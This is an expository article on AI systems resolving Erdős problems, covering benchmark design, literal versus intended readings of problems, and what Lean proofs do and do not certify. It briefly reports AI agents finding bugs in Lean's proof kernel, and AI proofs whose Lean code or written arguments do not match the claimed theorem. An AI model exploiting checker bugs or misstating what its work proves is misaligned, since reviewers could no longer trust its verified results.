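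They did not think much of the four new solutions. None would make a research paper, in their experts' view, and some were at the level of student exercises. The answer to problem 652 follows at once from a theorem that János Pach and Micha Sharir published in 1998, which the agent cited with the wrong exponents. They rated problem 1051 somewhat higher. It asks whether the sum

1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

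must be irrational when the whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … grow fast enough. They tentatively called the proof an early example of an AI system resolving a "slightly non-trivial" Erdős problem on its own, and it later grew into a research paper. The right expert, they thought, could easily have dealt with any of the others.

Problem 654 gives a sense of the level of these problems and shows how hard it can be to say which problem an answer solves. The question is whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample with n = 4m points, half on the vertical axis at heights ±3^k and half on the horizontal axis at positions ±2^k, where k runs through m consecutive whole numbers starting at 10.

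A circle meets a line at most twice, so a circle through four of these points would have to pass through two on each axis. By a theorem of school geometry, the two heights would then have the same product as the two horizontal positions, apart from sign. That would make a power of 3 equal to a power of 2, which is impossible here. From any point on the vertical axis, the 2m points on the horizontal axis give only m distances, because they come in mirror-image pairs. The other 2m − 1 points on the vertical axis give at most 2m − 1 more, so the total is at most 3m − 1, which is less than three quarters of n.

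This completely answers the question on Bloom's site. But Erdős had posed a weaker version elsewhere that also forbids three points on a line, a condition the counterexample violates because half of its points lie on one line. The agent noticed the extra condition and tried that version too, but got it wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore classed the agent's work as a partial solution, although it settled the formulation they had given it.

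The rediscoveries were modest too. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two mathematicians had answered problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Feng and colleagues thought it plausible that people had already found even the four new solutions but had not considered them worth publishing. They concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

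### Choosing the statements in advance

A team can avoid most of this sorting by settling the wording before any system sees the problems. Writing the statements in Lean is only part of that work, as an earlier test by George Tsoukalas and colleagues shows. In the test, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, an AI agent tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had by then translated into Lean, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. Every proof was correct, and there were no unstated conventions for the agent to get wrong. But the nine statements belonged to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those unambiguously resolved. Problem 741 depended on the meaning of "density", the agent settled two of the three parts of problem 12, and it settled only a variant of problem 138. The list contained whatever people had happened to formalize,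 including separate parts of problems and side questions of varying strength.

Adamczewski and Bloom began their own benchmark by choosing problems. Bloom went through 652 that were open in August 2026 and kept those he found most interesting and apparently most difficult. He also required that a solution in either direction would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. This left 65 problems, which became 68 conjectures because two of the problems needed more than one. Volunteers had already written Lean versions of 50 of the conjectures for a public library called Formal Conjectures. Where the library had several versions, Bloom picked the one that best represented the problem. Software translated the other 18 conjectures into Lean for Bloom to check.

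A program called Comparator enforces the chosen wording. It keeps its own copy of each statement and all the definitions the statement depends on, and it rejects any proof that changes a definition.

Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126, for a score of 3%, and its other attempts ran out of money. Its budget was larger than planned because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, and the software charged it at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. It also disproved problem 1 in that run, but the true cost was $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score. Further attempts with larger budgets and other settings brought the number of solved problems to five.

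| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n positive whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if any n of its points need only two after the removal of at most f(n) links, however slowly f grows? | No | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Take all sums of two different members of a set of n whole numbers. Must the number of primes dividing at least one sum outgrow every multiple of log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 |
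| 548 | Is the Erdős–Sós conjecture about trees in networks true? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to, but not including, 2, is there a two-colourable network such that networks of n points can avoid containing it only while they have at most about n^α links? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

These answers are much stronger than the four new ones from Aletheia. Erdős and Paul Turán studied problem 126 in their first joint paper, in 1934, and proved that the number of primes is at least a constant times log n. GPT-6 Astra raised this lower bound to a constant times √n and found three different proofs of bounds of this kind. Problem 1 concerns sets of n numbers whose subset sums are all different. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set, and their largest member is half of 2ⁿ. In 1998 Tom Bohman reduced this fraction to about 0.22. The model proved that it can be arbitrarily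 small for large enough n.

Because Bloom had committed himself beforehand, nobody had to ask afterwards whether these were the intended problems or whether anyone cared about them. This matters most when a solution is short. In the Aletheia study, a short argument was a reason to suspect a misreading. The proof of problem 548 is also short, but its brevity counts as elegance because the problem's statement had been public and vetted before the model found the proof.

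Vetting does not remove every doubt about what a success means. For problem 74, the Lean proof establishes only that such a network is impossible for some function f that grows without limit. If f had to grow absurdly slowly, the result would satisfy the formal statement but tell specialists little about the networks they had in mind. Somebody had to read the argument to find that it appears to work when f(n) is about log n / log log n, which grows slowly but not absurdly so. The formal statements may also contain mistakes. Epoch AI said in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that its staff were not Lean experts, that the 18 machine-translated conjectures might contain errors, and that it was looking for more reviewers.

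A score of 3% also understates how much mathematics the models can do, because they must write out the whole proof in Lean. The proof that settled the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it needed a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Results also depend on spending. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, whereas all attempts together, including 172 completed ones at problems that stayed unsolved, cost more than $220,000. By 29 October 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős* listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, but that total includes two months of solutions by people and AI systems elsewhere, and no single model achieved it on the benchmark's terms.

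### Larger counts with less sorting

Tao started a public wiki to track AI contributions to Erdős problems, and its numbers are much bigger. Jiang and colleagues tabulated its entries up to 30 June 2026, the last date it covers. They found 57 problems listed under standalone AI work, where people had no significant part in the result and nobody had found comparable earlier literature. For another 24, comparable literature was found afterwards, and for 37 the AI system had built on literature that was already known. A further 116 problems were listed under work by people and AI together, 77 under AI searches of the literature, and 184 under translating a known result or proof into a formal language.

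These numbers cannot be added up, because one problem may appear in several categories. They also cannot be turned into success rates, because contributors chose what to enter and did not record how many problems AI systems had tried. The entries include full, partial, unverified and even incorrect solutions, and the categories do not record whether an answer met the intended problem. The categories show that much of the activity was finding and formalizing known results. This agrees with a Scientific American report that AI had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly through a better kind of literature search.

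The largest screening run so far is OpenAI's. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company published 722 papers in 372 groups on 6 October 2026 and said it had given its model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 groups as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. That comes to about 234 full solutions, or just under 6% of the problems posed. The rate is rough because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, OpenAI selected and combined the model's outputs for the catalogue, and a group can hold several claims or several proofs of one claim.

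The October results are far more substantial than Aletheia's. They include the theorem that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and they cover 90 of the top 500 problems in an AI-made ranking of mathematical problems. Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the zeta function statement is a small task because it is nine lines long and uses the definition from Lean's standard library. Checking hundreds of less familiar problems requires the same slow work that Feng and colleagues did, and until somebody does it, we won't know what share of the October solutions are literal.

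Some indirect evidence suggests that the share is low. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, and a careless statement often fails through an overlooked special case. But a missing condition can also make a statement easy to prove, as with the Erdős–Straus conjecture. OpenAI's corrections do not help estimate the share, because it withdrew three papers over a shared sign error, which is a mistake in the reasoning rather than in the choice of question.

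### Hindsight and obscure problems

In the Aletheia study, the graders decided what a problem meant after reading an answer to it, which may have influenced their decision. They may have been more likely to look for a missing condition when a solution was three lines long than when it was long and clever. Problem 75 is consistent with this, since its solution was non-trivial and the team at first missed the flaw in the problem. Problem 397 is evidence against it, because the graders accepted a simple counterexample as an answer to the question Erdős had meant. Correctness was also partly a matter of judgement. Five mathematicians graded the agent's original proof for problem 1051, and one rejected it because a key step appealed to "standard" theorems without naming them. They argued but never agreed, and the team published the proof from another run instead.

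The remedy is to write down the intended statement, with all its conventions, before the run, so that the answer can't influence the choice of statement. Bloom did this, but the list still reflects his own judgement. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), a favourite subject of his. Another specialist might have chosen other problems, or other versions of them.

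Unselected lists also bias results towards neglected problems, because a system that tries everything will succeed first where nobody has tried before. Bloom started his collection for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine, to keep track of which Erdős problems had been solved and which had been forgotten, so he wanted a complete record rather than a test. By the spring of 2026, a run of AI successes on neglected problems had persuaded some people that all Erdős problems were trivial. Bloom responded on 16 April with a list of his ten favourites, he recalls in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, and within about a month it had settled the unit distance conjecture. Still, Epoch AI reported his rough estimate that by August AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the benchmark's calibre.

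Obscurity probably affects a problem's wording as well as its difficulty. A famous problem has appeared in many papers, so somebody would probably have noticed a missing condition, but an obscure one may have had no careful reader between Erdős and Bloom. Literal solutions should therefore be rarer among famous problems than in the Aletheia study, and more common in collections that software assembles from little-read papers.

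## Three Erdős problems in which the wording decided the result

Problems 124, 728 and 75 were obscure when AI systems worked on them in the winter of 2025–26. In each case the system produced a correct answer, and mathematicians then had to work out which version of the problem it had solved.

### Problem 124: does 1 count as a power?

At the end of November 2025 Boris Alexeev settled a version of problem 124 using Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. The problem starts from a finite list of different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. Erdős asked this for lists in which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3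 + 1/6 = 1. With these bases, 100 can be written as 3⁴ + 4² + 3.

The difficulty depends on whether d⁰, which equals 1, counts as a power of d. In the easy version it does, so each base supplies a 1. In the harder version the solver may use only the powers from dᵏ upwards, and the claim has to hold for every k ≥ 1. The harder version also requires that no number greater than 1 divides all the bases. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, an entry in the Formal Conjectures library, traces the easy version to a 1997 article by Erdős and the harder one to *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* by Burr, Erdős and colleagues (1996).

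The easy version follows from a criterion that J. L. Brown Jr. published in the *American Mathematical Monthly* in 1961. The available terms are listed in increasing order, starting with 1. If each later term is at most one more than the sum of all the terms before it, every positive whole number is a sum of distinct terms. Specialists still cite this criterion, for example in *Deletion thresholds and exponential examples for complete sequences* (2026).

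To see why, suppose that the terms so far add up to S and can make every whole number from 0 to S. Adding a new term x to each of those sums gives every whole number from x to S + x. If x is at most S + 1, there is no gap between the two ranges, so the terms can now make every whole number from 0 to S + x. The same argument then applies to the next term.

For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the terms begin with three 1s, one from each base. Sums of these 1s give every whole number up to 3, and the next terms all pass the test.

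| New term | Sum of earlier terms | Largest new term allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 10 | 11 |
| 9 | 17 | 18 |
| 16 | 26 | 27 |
| 27 | 42 | 43 |
| 49 | 69 | 70 |
| 64 | 118 | 119 |
| 81 | 182 | 183 |
| 243 | 263 | 264 |

A line of algebra shows that no later term can fail, for these bases or any others that qualify. Let x be the smallest power not yet used. If the next unused power of a base d is dᵉ, then the powers of d already used add up to

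1 + d + … + dᵉ⁻¹ = (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1).

Since dᵉ is at least x, this is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least x − 1. So x is at most one more than the sum of the earlier terms, as Brown's criterion requires.

That proves more than Erdős asked, since it covers every positive integer, not only the large ones. In *Completeness of exponentially increasing sequences*, van Doorn (2026) calls a sequence "complete" if its sums miss only finitely many positive integers and "entirely complete" if they miss none. The easy version requires only completeness, but Brown's criterion establishes entire completeness. Feng and colleagues describe the solution as a trivial reduction to the literature.

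### What happens without the 1s

If the 1s are removed, the smallest terms are 3 and 4, and nothing adds up to 1, 2, 5 or 6. These gaps matter, even though the question is only about large numbers, because small gaps lead to gaps among larger numbers. The powers from 3 to 81 add up to 260, so if some of them add up to a number, the rest add up to 260 minus that number. No selection makes 22, so none makes 238 either, and the next power, 243, is too big to use. In the same way, each small number that these powers can't make corresponds to a number near 260 that they can't make.

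For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the gaps continue as far as 581. After that, the powers up to 2,401 make every number from 582 to 6,861. The same step as before can extend this unbroken run forever only if each new power, x, is no larger than the count of numbers in the run. Because of the gaps at both ends, that count is always 1,163 less than the sum of the powers used. Without the 1s, the algebra guarantees only that this sum is at least x − 4, so the guaranteed count is 1,167 short of the x numbers needed.

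The actual powers usually leave room to spare, because the next unused powers of 3, 4 and 7 are seldom close together. They come fairly close at 4⁷ = 16,384, 7⁵ = 16,807 and 3⁹ = 19,683. When 16,384 is the next power, the run contains 16,937 numbers, so the step works with only 553 to spare. Finishing the proof requires showing that no later cluster of powers uses up the margin. That depends on how close powers of different numbers can get to one another, which Brown's criterion doesn't address. Burr and colleagues settled the case of 3, 4 and 7. Google DeepMind names Alexeev and Aristotle for the easy version, but for the general harder version it names only the people who conjectured it and no solver.

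### What Erdős may have meant

On 30 November, in a message preserved in Nguyễn and colleagues' thread, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in at least one source. He judged the problem about as hard as a mathematics competition question and said he would not be surprised if it had appeared in a competition, in which case it might have been in Aristotle's training data. He also objected to treating the problem as one that had resisted solution for 30 years. Erdős had posed the easy version in two fairly obscure collections in 1997, and Bloom himself had posted it on the site without trying to solve it.

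Bloom speculated that Erdős had miswritten the problem and had the harder version in mind. This is plausible because the paper with the harder version had appeared only a year before Erdős's 1997 statement. But Bloom also found it strange that the paper does not mention the easy argument. He took this as weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked the argument, in which case Erdős could have meant exactly what he wrote.

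The condition on common factors is another small piece of evidence against a slip. The easy version, as Google DeepMind gives it, has no such condition and does not need one, because the 1s make every remainder available. Without the 1s it would be false. The bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 qualify, since

1/2 + 1/5 + 1/8 + 1/11 + 1/14 + 1/17 ≈ 1.05,

but every sum of their higher powers is a multiple of 3. So if Erdős meant the harder version, he left out two things: the exclusion of the 1s and the condition that makes the question sensible without them. That is possible in a quick summary of old problems, but a single forgotten exponent would not explain it.

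Aristotle's proof is a literal solution if Erdős miswrote the question, and a solution to the intended problem, which turned out to be easy, if he did not. The distinction affects how the result is labelled but hardly affects the mathematics. Either way, number theorists have a short argument that a good student could have found, and they still want to know what happens without the 1s.

### Problem 728: a divisibility question with a free answer

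Problem 728 concerns factorials, the products n! = 1 × 2 × … × n. In 1968 Erdős proved that if a!b! divides n!, then a + b can exceed n by at most a constant times log n. In a 1975 paper with Ronald Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus, he made the right-hand side bigger by adding another factorial. The condition became

a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!

and the question was how far a + b could now exceed n. The version on Bloom's site asked for a and b to be at least a fixed fraction of n, and for the gap a + b − n to be larger than a constant times log n.

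Choosing a = n and b = n/2 meets those conditions and answers the question as written, without any number theory. The gap a + b − n then equals b, so both sides of the divisibility condition are n!b!, and every number divides itself. The gap is also n/2, which is far larger than any fixed multiple of log n once n is big.

Without this trick, the condition is restrictive. For example, when n = 10 and b = 5, a = 7 gives a gap of 2, and the divisibility holds because 10!2! is 12 times 7!5!. With a = 8 the gap is 3, and the divisibility fails because 10!3! is 4.5 times 8!5!.

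The repaired version rules out the trick with two conditions. Both a and b must lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, where ε is a small positive number, and the gap must lie between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂. The choice a = n breaks the first condition and, for large n, also the second, because the gap would be at least εn. The repaired problem is still worth solving because C₁ can be as large as one likes, so a positive answer shows that the extra factorial removes the limit Erdős had found in 1968. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* uses a similar window for the gap and notes that Bloom's site displayed a trivial version without it.

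### Agreeing on the question

Kevin Barreto and his friend Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics before leaving college, had been trying batches of Erdős problems on GPT-5.2 since December. They noticed that the model made no progress when they told it a problem was unsolved. According to Quanta Magazine, they learned to present problems to it as easier than they were.

On 4 January 2026, according to Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle had written in Lean from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the problem, but the statement on the site was vague, and nobody could say whether Erdős had intended that reading. Commenters on the site's forum agreed to count the proof as a partial result and identified the version they thought a full solution should address.

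The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be strengthened to cover that version. The model answered that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. For a while some people on the forum believed that a human had supplied a mathematical observation for the second attempt. Barreto explained that this was a misunderstanding, and Tao vouched for the result as the AI systems' own work. The forum user KoishiChan, who had often found older solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first, searched the literature but found none. Sothanaphan describes 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully resolved by AI alone.

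The forum participants had seen a first proof, decided it was not enough, and fixed the target before the second proof existed. They were therefore not adjusting the question to fit an answer they already had, which is an obvious suspicion when a problem is repaired. But the first attempt addressed the wrong reading, and the systems had not found the right one themselves. People told Barreto which one to try. Tao allowed for this when he called the solution "more or less" autonomous, after feedback on an initial attempt.

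### The proof of the repaired version

The proof considers only triples of the form n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. Write (r choose s) for the number of ways to pick s things from r. After cancelling factorials, the condition becomes

(m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m).

This holds exactly when no prime p divides the left side more times than it divides the right side. By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times p divides the right side, (2m choose m), equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For m = 5 and p = 2, the sum is 101 + 101 in binary, which has two carries, and (10 choose 5) = 252 = 2² × 63.

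The left side can fail to divide the right side when one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. This happened in the example with a = 8, where m + 3 = 8 = 2³, so the left side, (8 choose 3) = 56, has three factors of 2, while the right side, 252, has only two.

So the proof needs an m that produces many carries in base p without such a spike just above it, and the same m must work for every prime up to 2k. Larger primes impose no further condition on m. When m ranges over the numbers from M to 2M, its digits in base p behave much like random digits, and at least about a third of them are big enough to force a carry. For k near log M, the typical number of carries is at least of the order of log M / log log M. Spikes are usually no larger than a constant multiple of log log M, which grows much more slowly. Sothanaphan's write-up shows that the exceptions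 for all the relevant primes together number fewer than the integers between M and 2M, so some m satisfies every requirement at once.

This is genuine number theory, but Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used similar strategies for related questions. Within days, Pomerance found that he could extend one of his own older papers to get much the same result.

### How old is a repaired problem?

The question behind problem 728 dates from 1975, but GPT-5.2 and Aristotle proved a recent reformulation of it, so mathematicians had not spent fifty years trying to prove that statement. Tao wrote that Erdős had misformulated the problem and that the version in the intended spirit had emerged only "in the last few months". According to Sothanaphan, the forum was still deciding on 4 and 5 January which version counted as the problem.

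Tao suggested that the late repair helps to explain why nobody had published a solution. A specialist reading the old wording could have noticed a = n within a minute and concluded that the problem was trivial or badly stated, and neither conclusion would have led to a paper. The lack of a published solution since 1975 is therefore poor evidence that the repaired version was hard, and Pomerance's quick extension of his earlier work suggests that the right expert could have solved it.

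Problem 728 can still fairly be called an old question if that refers to what Erdős wanted to know, which was how much room the extra factorial creates. The new theorem gives some information about that. But a table of how long problems went unsolved would be misleading if it dated this one from 1975. It should count from when a competent reader could first have known what to prove.

The forum could also have chosen a stronger or weaker repair. Tao noticed that the proof works for gaps much larger than log n, up to exp(c√log n) for a small constant c. If the forum had asked for the largest possible gap, the same proof would have been a partial result, and if it had asked only for some small multiple of log n, an easier proof might have been enough. The original wording of a problem may not determine how strong the repaired version should be.

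### Problem 75: a missing limit on size

Problem 75, on colouring infinite networks, comes from a 1982 paper by Erdős, Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi. A set is countable if it is the same size as the set of whole numbers, which is called ℵ₀ (aleph-nought), and the next larger infinite size is ℵ₁. The problem is to find a network that needs ℵ₁ colours although each of its finite pieces contains a large set of points with no links between them. Specifically, for every ε > 0, any piece with n points must contain such a set of more than n^(1−ε) points once n is large enough. Erdős suggested that the set might even contain a fixed fraction of the n points.

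These demands work against each other. The whole network must need more than countably many colours, while every finite piece must contain a large set of points with no connections between them. The intended problem also requires the network to have only ℵ₁ points, a condition Erdős left out in 1995. *Problem #75*, a January 2026 copy of the entry on Bloom's site, still lacks it.

Aletheia answered the version without the condition, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem provides networks that need ℵ₁ colours, but in which the number of colours needed for a finite piece grows extremely slowly with its size. The agent chose one in which a piece with n points needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours, so a piece with 2⁶⁴ points, about 18 billion billion, needs no more than nine. Points of the same colour are never linked, so the most common colour supplies at least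 a ninth of the points, far more than the problem requires. The mathematics is substantial, but nearly all of it is Lambie-Hanson's. Feng and colleagues call the last step an immediate reduction that experts already knew.

Another internal Google DeepMind model solved the stronger version, with a fixed fraction. Its construction shows what the missing condition does. It starts with an ordered set D. The points of the network are the pairs (x, y) of elements of D with x before y, and each pair (x, y) is linked to every pair (y, z).

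Every finite piece of this network has the required property, because any n points include at least n/4 with no links between them, whatever the size of D. To show this, we toss a coin for each element of D that appears in the piece, and keep a pair (x, y) only if x came up heads and y came up tails. Each pair is kept with probability 1/4, so on average n/4 of the n pairs are kept, and some set of tosses keeps at least that many. Two kept pairs cannot be linked, because their shared element would have to be both heads and tails.

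The number of colours, however, depends on how big D is. Suppose first that D has ℵ₁ elements, which gives the network ℵ₁ points. There are at least ℵ₁ infinite strings of 0s and 1s, so each element of D can have its own string. Colour the pair (x, y) by the first place where the strings of x and y differ, together with the digit of x in that place. If (x, y) and (y, z) had the same colour, the strings of x and y would have the same digit in a place where they differ, which is impossible. There are only countably many places and two possible digits, so countably many colours are enough, and the network does not solve the problem.

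Now let D have more elements than there are infinite strings. A theorem of Erdős and Richard Rado says that, however one colours the pairs with countably many colours, some x, y and z in order will have all their pairs in one colour. But (x, y) and (y, z) are linked, so no such colouring is allowed and the network needs uncountably many colours. The construction works only for networks bigger than the intended problem permits. The intended size limit means that the network must need as many colours as it has points, so a solver cannot spread the links over a huge number of points. A finite network meets this condition only when every two points are linked. Infinite networks are less rigid, but the finite case shows how demanding the condition is.

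The model's proof also contained an invalid step. Feng and colleagues repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, which says that the number of infinite strings of 0s and 1s is ℵ₁. This let them choose a D for which the number of colours is exactly ℵ₁. They later found essentially the same argument in the 1982 paper by Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi. They could not tell from the model's logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or copied it.

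That discovery is strong evidence of what the proposers wanted. In their 1982 paper, Erdős and his colleagues included the construction with too many points and asked for a network with only ℵ₁ points. They would hardly have posed a question that their own paper answered. The earlier paper on problem 124 does not mention the easy argument, so Bloom could only guess what the proposers intended. Feng and colleagues printed the corrected statement of problem 75 without a solution.

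### Looking for the intended statement

A grader who judged by difficulty would have questioned the easy answers to problems 124 and 728 but accepted both answers to problem 75. The difficulty of a proof therefore does not show that it answers the intended question.

For problems 124 and 75, Erdős had already published the harder statement. After the proof, people repaired each problem by finding that statement again, and the AI systems' work did not address it. For problem 728, there was no better statement to find, so people had to write one. Because they did this before the second proof, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle could answer the repaired question themselves.

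## What a machine-checked proof does and does not settle

Aristotle wrote its proofs for problems 124 and 728 in Lean, and Lean accepted both. That ruled out errors in the reasoning but didn't show what Erdős had meant. Several recent studies measure how often a formal statement fails to express the intended problem.

### What Lean certifies

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user first writes the theorem as a formal statement, in which every term has an exact definition. Mathlib, the library that most Lean users share, defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r. The user or an AI system then proves the statement by showing that if m = r + r and n = s + s, then m + n = (r + s) + (r + s). Lean expands this proof into elementary steps and passes them to the kernel, a small trusted program that checks them by the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

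Nearly all mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. They allow users to treat statements that imply each other as equal, to pick an element from any nonempty collection, and to merge objects declared equivalent. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. A gap in the proof, which Lean users mark with the word "sorry", appears in the list as an extra axiom.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard recommends asking four questions about a Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not some other? Could the proof depend on a bug in the kernel? Software can address all but the first. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes the same distinction. It also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with "malicious" code and recommends always running them through Comparator,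 the program that protected the wording in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

Bugs in Lean's kernel are a real concern because AI agents are good at finding them. After two rounds of kernel bugs in August 2026, Lean's developers added four more kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent if set theory is. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, so a fault in one compiler is unlikely to affect both.

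A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the article published alongside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, but the written argument was still wrong. They also found places where OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code prove different intermediate estimates, though they do not claim that the paper is mistaken.

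Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and he notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

### How a formal statement goes wrong

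Operations in Lean must always return a value, even where mathematicians would call the result undefined. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so subtraction stops there, and division rounds down to a whole number.

| Expression | Kind of number | Usual value | Value in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − 3 + 3 | natural | 2 | 3 |
| (1/2) × 2 | natural | 1 | 0 |
| 1/0 | rational | undefined | 0 |

These conventions don't lead to contradictions, because the theorems in Mathlib include the conditions they need. For example, the rule that x · (1/x) = 1 requires x to be nonzero. But the conventions can change what a statement means. The statement "1/x is never 0" is true in ordinary mathematics but false in Lean, where 1/0 is defined as 0.

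Suppose somebody states the Erdős–Straus conjecture in Lean and forgets to specify fractions. For n > 4, the left side, 4/n, rounds down to 0. So do 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4 is a solution for every such n. For n = 3 and n = 4, the left side is 1, and x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3 works. A reader would see the usual formula, but the statement is now easy to prove.

Buzzard gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The formal statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. It compiles but is false, because a, b and c can all be 0.

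A theorem is empty if nothing satisfies its conditions. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library once contained a definition of polynomials with odd coefficients that required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. All the coefficients above a polynomial's highest power are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Anyone could have proved both that every such polynomial has a root at 17 and that none does. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the highest power to be odd.

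Definitions can also fail in a single overlooked case. The library defined a group as having polynomial growth if the number of elements reachable in at most n steps is at most C · nᵈ for some constants C and d. In the integers, with steps of ±1, this number is 2n + 1, so C = 3 and d = 1 work for every n ≥ 1. But the definition also covered n = 0, where the count is 1 and the bound is 0 unless d = 0, since Lean sets 0⁰ equal to 1. With d = 0, the count can never exceed C, so the definition excluded every infinite group.

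*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates two other errors with the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (such as an interval with its endpoints) has a maximum. One Lean version omits the condition "nonempty", which makes the statement false. Another reverses the quantifiers. The theorem requires a single point x whose value is at least as high as that of every point y, but this version requires only that for every y there is some x with a value at least as high. That is trivially true, because x can be y itself.

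Errors that make a statement false or trivial are the easiest to catch, because a prover will soon refute or prove the statement. An error that leaves the statement hard, but different from the intended one, can go unnoticed for years.

### How often it happens

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that its library holds 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures, and that contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations.

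| Origin of the error | Corrections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The translator misstated the text, for example by dropping a condition | 140 | 48% |
| The translator overlooked how Lean handles numbers or other objects | 103 | 35% |
| The text relied on an unstated convention | 23 | 8% |
| The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | 5% |
| The translator misplaced a bracket or made a similar slip | 9 | 3% |
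| The original problem was wrong | 1 | 0.3% |

Translators caused 252 of the 291 errors, or 87%. The one faulty original is problem 728. Unstated conventions, the main cause of mismatches in the Aletheia study, account for far fewer of the errors here. Writing a problem in Lean forces people to spell out conventions, but they can make new mistakes when translating it.

Dividing 291 by 7,559 gives about 4%, but that leaves out errors nobody has found. An audit of 100 statements from an early version of the library gives a better estimate. The auditors found 14 that did not match their sources, which they treat as a minimum. Seven of the 14 differed slightly from the intended problem but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. At most two had a trivial solution. None of the 100 was an open problem, and half were supporting material such as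 tests and textbook facts, so the error rate for open conjectures could well differ.

Provers are now one of the main ways to find these errors. Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof, its system for finding Lean proofs, on the whole library, and the people who inspect its results mostly find misformalizations. AlphaProof exposed a flaw in a draft of problem 918, which concerns a network with ℵ₂ points (ℵ₂ is the next infinite size after ℵ₁) that needs ℵ₂ colours. The draft required every part with ℵ₁ points to need exactly ℵ₀ colours. No network qualifies if a "part" may leave out links, because ℵ₁ points without links need only one colour. Commenters on Bloom's site noticed this, and AlphaProof found a trivial solution even when a part must keep all the links between its points. The corrected condition is at most ℵ₀ colours, as Erdős and Hajnal had written in 1968.

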